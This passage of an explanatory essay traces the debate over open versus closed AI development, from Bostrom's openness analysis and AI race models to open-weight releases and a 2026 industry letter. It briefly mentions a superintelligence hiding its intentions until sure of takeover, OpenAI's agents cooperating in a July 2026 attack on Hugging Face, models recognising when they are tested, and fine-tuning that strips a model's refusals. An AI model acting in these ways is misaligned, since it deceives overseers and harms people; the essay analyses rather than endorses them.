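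This is a good reason to revise the argument, though "can't improve" is too strong. Users can retrain an open-weight model to do particular tasks better. The revision also depends on training being expensive, so a discovery that made it very cheap would bring back the old worry. Some people saw the importance of computing power at the time. Ruben raised it in a comment on the original essay, and Hibbard's reply three months later was largely about it.

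A second change, at least as important, is that the leading laboratories now mostly keep their best models closed. In 2015 Alexander was objecting to a plan in which a leading laboratory would publish its most advanced work and give up its lead. By 2026 the best closed models were, by his estimate, about six months ahead of the best open ones, and he expected them to stay there. Dr. Good can therefore keep a lead even though open models exist. If the closed models are safe and an open one is dangerous, he argued, the closed ones will have six months to warn people and prepare defences. He added that nobody, including the large companies, yet knows how to make AI safe. If an open-weight developer took the lead, his original argument would apply again.

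Alexander's view of power had also changed, though he didn't say so. In 2015 he joked about rich people having better AIs. In 2026 he wrote that open weights might make "the difference between being free yeomen vs. corporate serfs", because people truly own only the models they can download. He thought supporters of open weights deserved a chance to show that good people's AIs could defend everyone, although he would be shocked if they succeeded.

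### Waiting for the first incident

Alexander didn't think open weights would last. He expected criminals to use them for hacking and perhaps for terrorism, and governments to ban them afterwards. But he saw no point in campaigning for a ban before that happened. He concluded from 9/11, Covid-19 and the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face that the public hates preparing for disasters but is eager to act once they happen. He thought people who demand action early use up their influence and usually lose, so they should do it only when waiting for the first incident would leave it too late to act.

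A superintelligence planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. By contrast, criminals using open models for hacking might do billions of dollars of damage, but Alexander thought governments would step in long before the internet collapsed.

Bioterrorism is harder to classify. Alexander found some comfort in Wikipedia's list of attacks by people outside governments, in which the median number of deaths is zero. He also argued that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, so the first result might be an anthrax letter campaign that kills two people instead of one, and governments would then ban everything. But the median shouldn't be reassuring, because it describes a typical attack and people fear an exceptional one.

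He acknowledged a stronger counterargument, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. The first incident would then be the catastrophe. To illustrate with invented numbers, if serious attempts occur at random, once every five years on average, and AI takes three years to go from the first level to the second, the probability of no attempt in that time is e^(−3/5), or about 55%. If AI takes only one year, the probability is about 82%.

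Alexander replied that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If AI raised the rate to one attack a year, those probabilities would fall to 5% and 37%, so his reply is strong if AI improves slowly and much weaker if it improves fast. He also expected hacking alone to alarm governments enough, but past hacking is not encouraging. The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya attack did about $10 billion of damage, and governments responded mainly with sanctions and criminal charges.

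The plan also needs investigators to recognize the first incident. Someone who runs a model on his own computer leaves no record with the company that made it, and the FBI took almost seven years to name the scientist it blames for the anthrax letters of 2001. A ban would come after people had downloaded the model. If governments acted quickly, people would still have models about as dangerous as the one used in the first attack, but far more dangerous ones would not yet be public. China produces the best open-weight models, as Alexander noted, so a ban in the United States alone would not stop their release.

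## Nick Bostrom's analysis of openness and the race model

Alexander and OpenAI's founders mostly argued about whether AI should be open or closed. Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, asked which parts of the work a developer should share, and when. He released *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* as a technical report in 2016 and published it in *Global Policy* the next year. He thanked, among others, all three founders of DeepMind, the laboratory OpenAI's founders wanted to counterbalance, for their comments, though they may not have agreed with him.

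### What to share, and when

| What a developer could share | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good now, risky shortly before superintelligence | Spreads useful techniques, but later makes the race closer |
| Data | Much the same as for science and code | Some data is private, and many data sets help with only one application |
| Safety methods | Good, if they don't reveal too much else | Every developer can use them, and outsiders can improve them |
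| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Helps projects whose goals many people share, and builds trust between rivals |

Bostrom's assessment of openness about science and code depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it is far off, whatever a developer publishes today would have spread by then anyway, so publishing it now does little to tighten the final race. A developer could therefore be open at first and close up later, as Sutskever had privately proposed in January 2016. But Bostrom pointed out that a developer who can close up at any time can't credibly promise to share advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons for being open.

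In the short term, Bostrom favoured almost every kind of openness. Software and ideas don't run out when more people use them, so giving them away spreads existing techniques at almost no cost. He expected only a small gain, because the leading companies already published much of their research. Over a longer period, requiring every company to publish might discourage investment, since a company earns less from an idea that its rivals can use for free. One laboratory choosing to publish would probably speed up progress. He thought faster progress was good on balance, and mentioned that self-driving cars might save many of the 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year.

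Bostrom listed cyberattacks and new tools for terrorists among the short-term dangers, but didn't think they outweighed the benefits of openness. He was writing mainly about general algorithms, which a criminal would still have had to turn into a working system. A criminal who downloads a trained model doesn't have to do that work, so Bostrom's favourable conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to open weights.

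### Three long-term effects

For the long term, Bostrom considered the control problem and what he called the political problem, which is how to get the people who control advanced AI to use it for the common good. The political problem includes misuse and concentration of power. He thought openness could affect the two problems in three ways: by making AI arrive sooner, making the race to build it closer, and getting more outsiders involved.

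The earlier arrival of superintelligence matters most to anyone who gives priority to people alive today. Almost 1% of them die each year, and a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Even by that standard, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point. For someone who counts future generations equally, an earlier date mostly means less time to solve the control problem, although the AI might come in time to prevent another catastrophe, such as an engineered plague. Safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway, so more openness would speed up other AI research more than theirs. Bostrom gave these considerations little weight because he expected openness to change the date only modestly.

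Bostrom took the involvement of outsiders more seriously. Developers constantly find out what their system can do but get much less feedback on whether it is safe. They can therefore deceive themselves more easily about safety, so outside critics are most useful there. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone, than on improving someone else's product. The argument reverses for an unusually altruistic group, because outsiders would dilute its concern for safety. Bostrom warned that most groups will believe they are unusually altruistic, whether or not they are.

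Openness about capabilities would also let a government see when to take over a leading project. Openness about code would make a takeover harder, because the work would be spread across many groups and countries. Bostrom wasn't sure which effect was better, since that depends on who would control the AI if the government did not.

### Time to pause

Bostrom objected to late openness mainly because it could take away a careful developer's chance to pause. Some safety work may be possible only on a finished system. He supposed that designing, installing and testing the controls takes six months after the rest of the AI works.

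Suppose it takes six months to make an AI safe. A developer twelve months ahead of its closest rival can do this work and still be six months ahead. If the lead is only four months, the rival catches up two months before the work is finished, and the developer has to either launch an AI it hasn't made safe or let someone less careful go first. If eight months of the twelve-month lead come from unpublished methods and the other four from better computers, publishing the methods cuts the lead to four months.

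Besides having a sufficient lead, a developer must begin its pause before the danger passes the acceptable limit, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of pauses. If the developer notices the danger only afterwards, it has started too late, however far ahead it is. It also has to know how long its lead is, and rivals may hide their progress.

How long a company can pause for safety work depends on its lead over its closest competitor, open or closed. Alexander estimated in 2026 that the best open models trail by six months. That would leave just enough time for six months of safety work, but only if no other closed laboratory is nearer. A company may therefore have no time to pause even if it keeps its own model secret.

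Safety measures can also make an AI less capable. Bostrom gave the example of a safe AI that runs 100 times slower than an unsafe one. If the safe AI started doing research a year earlier, the unsafe one could match that year's work in less than four days. The safe AI's developer could make up some of the difference if it had far more computers, or if its rivals were still a long way from having a working system.

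Bostrom thought the handicap might last only until researchers found less burdensome safety methods. If it was permanent, the leading developer might use its head start to arrange worldwide cooperation to prevent the launch of unsafe AI. That would protect against loss of control, but a developer powerful enough to arrange it would also frighten anyone worried about concentration of power.

### Would many AIs restrain one another?

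OpenAI's founders had hoped that many AIs of similar strength would keep the dangerous ones in check. Bostrom called this argument for openness "quite problematic". Even if no AI could dominate the others, he argued, they would not necessarily serve people. He compared them to modern humans, whose competition with one another over thousands of years did little to help the other human species, which are now extinct.

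The AIs may also fail together. Openness probably increases the number of developers, but it encourages them to build on the same code, so there might be more AIs with less variety among them. For example, there might be five guardian AIs that each fail with probability 0.1, where one working guardian is enough to prevent a disaster. If the failures are independent, all five fail with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 cases. But if a common flaw has a 0.05 probability of disabling them all, they all fail in at least one in 20 cases, which is at least 5,000 times as often.

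Each guardian can still have an overall failure rate of 0.1, so someone who tested them one at a time would notice no difference. Adding more copies wouldn't help much, because 50 copies would share the flaw just as five do. Independent guardians are also less reassuring if at least three of the five have to work, because they then fall short about once in 117 cases.

Different AIs can also interact in ways nobody planned. Bostrom mentioned the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, partly because simple trading programs reacted to one another. More capable AIs might cooperate against people, and OpenAI's agents did cooperate in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Even a stable balance could end if one AI made a technological breakthrough.

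Bostrom did describe assumptions under which the founders' plan could work. One was that AIs with the same design would restrain one another as long as they had different goals. Separate developers would give them different goals, whereas a single developer would want all its AIs to work for itself. Another was that no AI would be strong enough to seize power, alone or with allies. The AIs would then compete to offer people good deals, as companies compete for customers, under a state powerful enough to make them obey the law. Without such a state, Bostrom thought people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by allying themselves with whichever great power seemed likely to win.

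The assumption about goals is the weakest. Two AIs can have different goals and still share a fault in how they learned them, so that neither pursues the goal its developer intended. The need for a strong state is awkward for the founders, who wanted to avoid depending on any single power. But including one makes their plan more plausible than it was in the Backchannel interview, because the state would be responsible for stopping the AIs that individuals couldn't stop.

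Bostrom also disagreed with the founders about what to aim for. He thought openness made it less likely that a small group would control the future, which appealed to him. But it also made a singleton less likely, and he thought the lack of one might be catastrophic. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a world order in which many people share the decisions. He worried that some future technology might make attack much easier than defence. If anyone could cheaply make a microorganism that devastated the natural world, and nobody could afford to protect against it, then having more independent powers would make it more likely that one of them would release it.

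Joy and Hibbard had the same disagreement about attack and defence. If defence is easy, spreading AI widely does little harm and protects against tyranny. If attack is easier, someone has to be able to stop everyone else, and Bostrom's solution depends on that authority being good and staying good. He thought that a closer race increased existential risk, even after counting its political benefits.

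### Racing to the precipice

Bostrom had already helped to describe such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

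The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e is the enmity between the teams, ranging from 0, when they don't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might see a rival country's success as almost that bad, and accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

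Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by esε/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the extra risk of ε in those cases lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects are equal when s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

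If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/K, capped at 1, where K = en − e + 1. Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks. The probability of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) if μ is below K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to reduce its own safety below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then slightly less than s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Letting the leader win is at least as good when s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.1, the leader takes a 90% risk of disaster to stay ahead. Averaged over all possible gaps, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e.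 Otherwise it is that amount plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

The table applies these formulas to some example values.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Disaster if nobody knows anything | Disaster if each team knows only itself | Disaster if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
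| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The first row shows why information can be dangerous. Two teams that know nothing about capability take no risks, because a small cut in safety would rarely change who won. Once they can see each other's capability, they know exactly when a cut would change the result. In three-quarters of these races, the gap in capability is less than 1, and the leader gives up some safety to stay ahead.

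In this model, the teams are always safest when they know nothing, but more information is sometimes safer than less. In the last row, where enmity is low and precautions strongly affect the result, the teams are safer if everything is public than if each knows only its own strength. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own strength, because a weak team taking big risks is then less likely to win.

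Bostrom cited this result as a reason for caution about revealing capabilities, but the model can also represent other kinds of openness. Publishing code would make teams more alike and so lower μ. For two hostile teams with full information, reducing μ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 42% to 67%. A credible promise to share the benefits would lower e. With μ at 2, halving e reduces the risk from 42% to 23%. Bostrom suggested that developers could own shares in one another or set up joint projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits.

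The percentages don't predict anything about real laboratories, because nobody knows how to measure μ or e for them. The model is also heavily simplified. Each team makes one choice and can't respond to the others. All teams feel the same enmity, and the one with the highest score always wins. Precautions always slow a team down, although in reality they may also make a product more reliable. Governments don't intervene, and teams can't make binding agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits but thought the model still gave useful insights.

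### When it helps to know about rivals

Later models show that the result about information depends on those simplifications. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the choice between safety and speed but adds luck. The stronger of two countries is more likely to win but can still lose, and a number m determines how large its advantage is. A country that is ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and more than 99% of the time when m is 10.

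Countries that learn they are close in capability still cut safety to win, but those that learn they are far apart compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is safer when capabilities are public than when each country knows only its own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. As an example of ignorance about a rival encouraging a race, they quote Albert Einstein, who said after the Second World War that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

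In September 2026 the economists Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models rivals that can watch and respond to each other. The paper was prompted by a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies slow down so that safety research can catch up. In the model, two companies continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety improves at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable AI is ahead of what safety research can handle, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits.

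If that risk is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and each can hold back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a company can build a lead before its rival can respond. So Fudenberg and Koh favour openness about capabilities, including those of models that a company uses only internally.

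This doesn't contradict the 2013 calculations. The teams in the 2013 model chose only once, so they could use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Companies that choose repeatedly can also use it to check that a rival is keeping to a slower pace. Real developers choose repeatedly, so the 2026 model describes them better on this point, though it covers only two companies and assumes that their actions don't affect the speed of safety research. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries, too, might agree to a moratorium out of self-interest. In its model, each country chooses between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe.

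In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) also provide some evidence about how people behave in such a race. They paired volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

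The researchers had predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%, but found no significant difference. They then looked for other patterns in the 338 players' choices. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, which fits the idea that one careless competitor makes others careless. Players who were ahead tended to take fewer risks, but the evidence was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Because the researchers searched for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The experiment also differed from the 2013 model, in which a disaster hurts every team, because a player's setback hurt nobody else.

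### Krakovna's compromise

Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, used Bostrom's analysis in August 2016 to argue for partial openness. She distinguished technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as a developer's goals, its forecasts and the membership of its ethics board. She said Bostrom thought openness about strategic information was probably beneficial, which was a little more favourable than his mixed verdict on openness about forecasts.

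She thought technical information could be published, except for the code that pursues an AI's goal. Papers were safer to publish, in her view, because a neural network's results also depend on the hardware and on many settings that researchers adjust by trial and error. An AGI running on released code might be hard to shut down or to stop from copying itself across the internet. But releasing no code at all was impractical, because researchers want recognition and want others to be able to repeat their work.

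Krakovna saw that outsiders would find it hard to check what a company was sharing, so she proposed joint guidelines, written by the leading companies, instead of a strict rule. She thought this would have little downside. Voluntary guidelines are a sensible start, but they are weakest when a race is close, because a company under pressure can withhold whatever would help its rivals and still claim to be complying.

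Her distinction between publishing papers and releasing code has also held up less well than she hoped, as the two students who copied GPT-2 showed. Papers are less help in copying a model when training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the need for computing power now provides much of the protection she expected from withholding code. Open weights don't fit neatly into her categories, but they are closest to the complete release she opposed, since people can run them immediately.

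In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the training data and methods, which was more secrecy than Krakovna wanted. This was closer to the policy that Bostrom's analysis supports for the period shortly before superintelligence, which is to share safety work but keep the science and code secret.

### Did computing power become decisive?

Bostrom predicted that if everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data. Influence over AI would then go largely to those who were already rich and powerful, because computing power can be bought. He thought one company was more likely to make a crucial discovery alone than to own most of the world's computing power.

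But he also saw how openness could help a small group, if ideas were scarcer than computers. Suppose AI requires five new ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one. A team of ten has a 65% chance of finding each. If everyone works in secret and needs all five, the team is nearly 12,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher (6.5⁵). If others have already published four, the team is only 6.5 times as likely. Bostrom didn't claim to know whether ideas or computers would be scarcer.

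*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80 to 90% of the performance of the best language models to the amount of computing used to train them. It compares the training computing of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering many academic subjects. The computing used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold in that period, while improvements in methods that spread across the field were equivalent to only about a 7.5-fold increase in computing.

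Methods mattered more below the frontier. Computing explained only about a third of the differences in scores across all 809 models. Among the major developers, the computing needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, and some developers used computing far more efficiently than others. A small developer can therefore match an older frontier model with much less computing, but that doesn't let it catch up with the newest one.

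These figures are rough, because companies keep many of the details secret and Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates for some of the most important models. They got similar results when they left those models out. The figures also exclude reasoning models, which do much more computing while they answer. When the ten reasoning models they had data for were added, training explained somewhat less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor.

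Bostrom's forecast assumed open algorithms, but the leading companies stopped publishing theirs, so events since then are only an imperfect test of it. Computing power became decisive anyway, partly because enough knowledge spread through earlier papers and through employees who changed jobs. He was also right that wealth would matter. OpenAI began as a small nonprofit and needed Microsoft's money to remain a leader. So far no company has most of the world's computing power.

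The result weakens part of his case against openness. He expected open development to increase the number of developers with nearly the best AI, but few can afford the computers, as Alexander acknowledged in 2026. Publishing the algorithms can still narrow the gap between those few, and the pausing example applies even if only one rival is close behind.

Bostrom's forecast was also about algorithms. Publishing weights has a different effect, because people who could not have afforded to train the model can use it.

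## The argument for open models since 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights online, where anyone could download them. By mid-March a group at Stanford University had spent less than $600 retraining the smallest version to follow instructions, and hobbyists were running it on laptops.

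That July, Meta deliberately released Llama 2. Almost anyone could use it commercially, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users, in effect Meta's largest rivals, had to ask permission. By then OpenAI had stopped explaining how it built its models, and others took over the argument for openness.

### What the new advocates wanted

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and he didn't want a handful of companies to control that information. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic of stirring up fear to get regulations that would shut out open-source competitors.

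Marc Andreessen, an investor who had helped write the first popular web browser, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that an AI was no more likely than a toaster to come alive and kill people. He wanted no legal barriers to open source, and thought the greater danger was that China would win the race for AI.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the free AI course fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in advance, because the harm depends on what people use it for. He preferred regulating uses over licensing, because he thought licensing would force governments to monitor who was training models and would leave the unrestricted versions with a few companies and states.

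On 31 October 2023, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI safety, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a joint statement. Its signers included LeCun and Andrew Ng. They accepted that people could abuse open models, but said this was also true of closed ones, and that public access and scrutiny made technology safer. They also wanted independent researchers to be able to study the models and new companies to be able to compete.

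These arguments, like those made at OpenAI's launch, drew on a fear of concentrated power, but much else had changed. Altman and Musk had taken superintelligence seriously and offered openness as protection against it. LeCun and Andreessen thought the fear of superintelligence was unfounded, so they didn't have to show that many AIs would restrain a dangerous one. When advocates said openness improved safety, they now mostly meant that outsiders could find a model's flaws, and they also cited competition and national advantage.

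Releasing weights rather than research gave a working model to the public, including criminals. This strengthened the argument that open models prevent power from being concentrated, but made it harder to answer concerns about misuse.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came closest to reviving the answer to Dr. Evil. In a July 2024 essay that accompanied the release of Llama 3.1, he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors. This improves on Altman's version by explaining who would restrain bad actors and why they would win. But more computing power helps only if the defenders have time to use it, and they may have none against someone who has already released a pathogen. Zuckerberg's plan also relies on powerful institutions to protect everyone else, even though his argument is about spreading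 power.

### Where the comparison with free software fails

Supporters of open models often point to Linux, which is both open and secure. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) agreed that open source had been good for most software and most AI until then. But they argued that some foundation models (general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks) likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first.

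Their main reason was that people can't repair a model the way they repair a program. When someone reports a flaw in ordinary software, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines, fix them and send out an update. A flaw in a model may take long and expensive research to understand, and there may be no simple fix. Even if the developer produces a safer version, nobody has to install it, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. Linus's law therefore doesn't fully apply to models, because having many people examine a model may help find its flaws but doesn't make them easy to fix.

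Because anyone can also retrain the weights, a developer's tests before release can't establish how the model will behave afterwards.

Seger and colleagues thought developers could get many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways. They could release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, give approved researchers and auditors deeper access, and let the public take part in decisions about AI. These measures would help with scrutiny but do less to limit the concentration of power, because the company would still decide who gets access. A researcher who needs a company's permission to study its model may also hesitate to criticise it.

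They conceded that the models of 2023 probably weren't capable enough for the most extreme harms, such as helping people make new biological weapons. Their concern was with the more capable models that developers would build later, and somebody would have to notice when a model became capable of such harms.

### Risk compared with what?

A language model can supply facts about dangerous pathogens, but so can a library. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore asked what open models add. They called this marginal risk, meaning the extra risk from releasing a model's weights compared with closed models, web search or other technology that people already have. They proposed six steps for assessing it. One of their examples was software that automatically searches other programs for security flaws:

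1. **Identify the threat.** Lone hackers, small groups or governments might use a model to find flaws and then break into computers.
2. **Assess the existing risk.** Attackers already have automatic tools, some of them free. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** Defenders run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and use several layers of protection so that one failure isn't enough.
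4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model for this purpose. A company can monitor a closed model more easily, but a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.** Defenders can use AI too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
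6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, that they will use them, and that more capable models won't greatly favour attack.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond closed models and existing technology. It found that this risk was low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities but high for fake sexual images of real people. Anyone can retrain an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and people had already done this on a large scale. The method can therefore count against open models, even though the paper's 25 authors included people who worked for Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company.

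Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. By their count, the discussion of cybersecurity by Seger and colleagues left out three of the six steps, including evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. But waiting for better evidence is risky, because developers can't recall weights and it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is complete.

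The answer also depends on what the new model is compared with. In an invented example, an attacker succeeds 1% of the time with web search, 3% with last year's open model and 3.3% with a new one. The new model adds 2.3 percentage points compared with web search, but only 0.3 compared with last year's model. If developers always compare a release with the previous one, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Ten releases that each raise the attacker's chance of success by a tenth would take it from 3% to nearly 8%.

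In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative, so their method doesn't address the danger OpenAI's founders had in mind in 2015. They also acknowledged that the method can't cover risks nobody has thought of and offers no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Most developers had tested open models by asking them for something harmful and counting the refusals. Such a test shows little about a model that anyone can retrain. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model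 from scratch.

They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version in biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competitions. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its High level of danger, and with open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

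The biology training made a considerable difference. In OpenAI's tests, the model beat o3 by one point on one measure and did worse on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, it did about as well as o3 overall and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The hacking training achieved little. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a professional-level set. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

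OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss added a little biological risk and did not substantially advance what people could already do. OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, but some of its choices made the test harder to pass. The researchers gave gpt-oss special training that the other open models did not get, so they probably overstated its lead over them.

The comparison with o3 is less convincing. For biology, it used a version of o3 that never refuses, to represent what attackers might get by evading o3's safeguards. If attackers can't reliably evade them, gpt-oss adds more risk than the comparison suggests.

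Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider total risk as well as marginal risk, since a series of releases that each add a little risk could eventually reach a dangerous level. They thought that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach OpenAI's High level, which in biology means giving beginners real help in creating known threats.

Testing a model at release also can't show what people will do with it later. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a November proposal for managing these releases, recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new assessment. It adds that testing has become harder because the most capable models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A reassessment can warn defenders and inform decisions about the next model, but developers can't recall the one they have already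 released.

### A letter with 25 signatories

Meta, once the best-known American supporter of open weights, was moving away from them. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source. In April 2026 the company launched a new model, Muse Spark, and kept its weights private.

The best open models were now coming from China. Several states and federal agencies banned DeepSeek from government devices in 2025, but that July the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to encourage American companies to release open models, partly so that the rest of the world would build on American technology.

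On 16 July 2026 Moonshot launched its model Kimi K3 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. OpenAI and Anthropic had already warned Washington about strong Chinese open models, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune. Supporters of open weights replied with an open letter on 24 July. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

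Most of the letter is about prosperity. It argues that with open weights, a hospital or a small company can adapt a good model without training one, keep its data private, and avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories also defended distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) as a standard technique and asked lawmakers to deal separately with unlawful copying. The timing mattered because, as TechRadar reported, the White House was accusing China of stealing from Anthropic. Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that the letter doesn't mention China or Moonshot.

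On safety, the signatories admitted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They added that closed models can also be stolen or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". With open models, many teams can look for weaknesses and develop protections.

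The point about hidden failures is a good one. The comparison with open source software has a problem that Seger and colleagues described in 2023: finding a flaw in a model doesn't remove it from the copies people already have. An open model can also become a single point of failure if thousands of products depend on it and, as Bostrom warned, share its flaws. The letter's examples of defence all concern cybersecurity, where a company can fix its software within days. The letter doesn't discuss loss of control, the main subject of the argument in 2015, or biological weapons, against which defenders may need months to make and distribute a vaccine.

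### Who signed, and what they sell

The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Andreessen's investment firm, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) observed that those three led in closed models and had the most to gain from a crackdown on open ones. But OpenAI and Google soon signed, as did Amazon and Musk's SpaceX. An updated copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August, still without Anthropic.

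Many of the signatories make money when other people use open models. Nvidia sells the chips, and Shepard pointed out that wider use of open models could increase its sales. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run the models. Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing them, and investors such as Andreessen fund startups that would otherwise have to pay for closed ones. In the letter, the signatories warn against leaving AI "in the hands of a few providers", but Nvidia, which published it, dominates the market for AI chips. Kapoor and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that open models would do little to reduce that kind of concentration.

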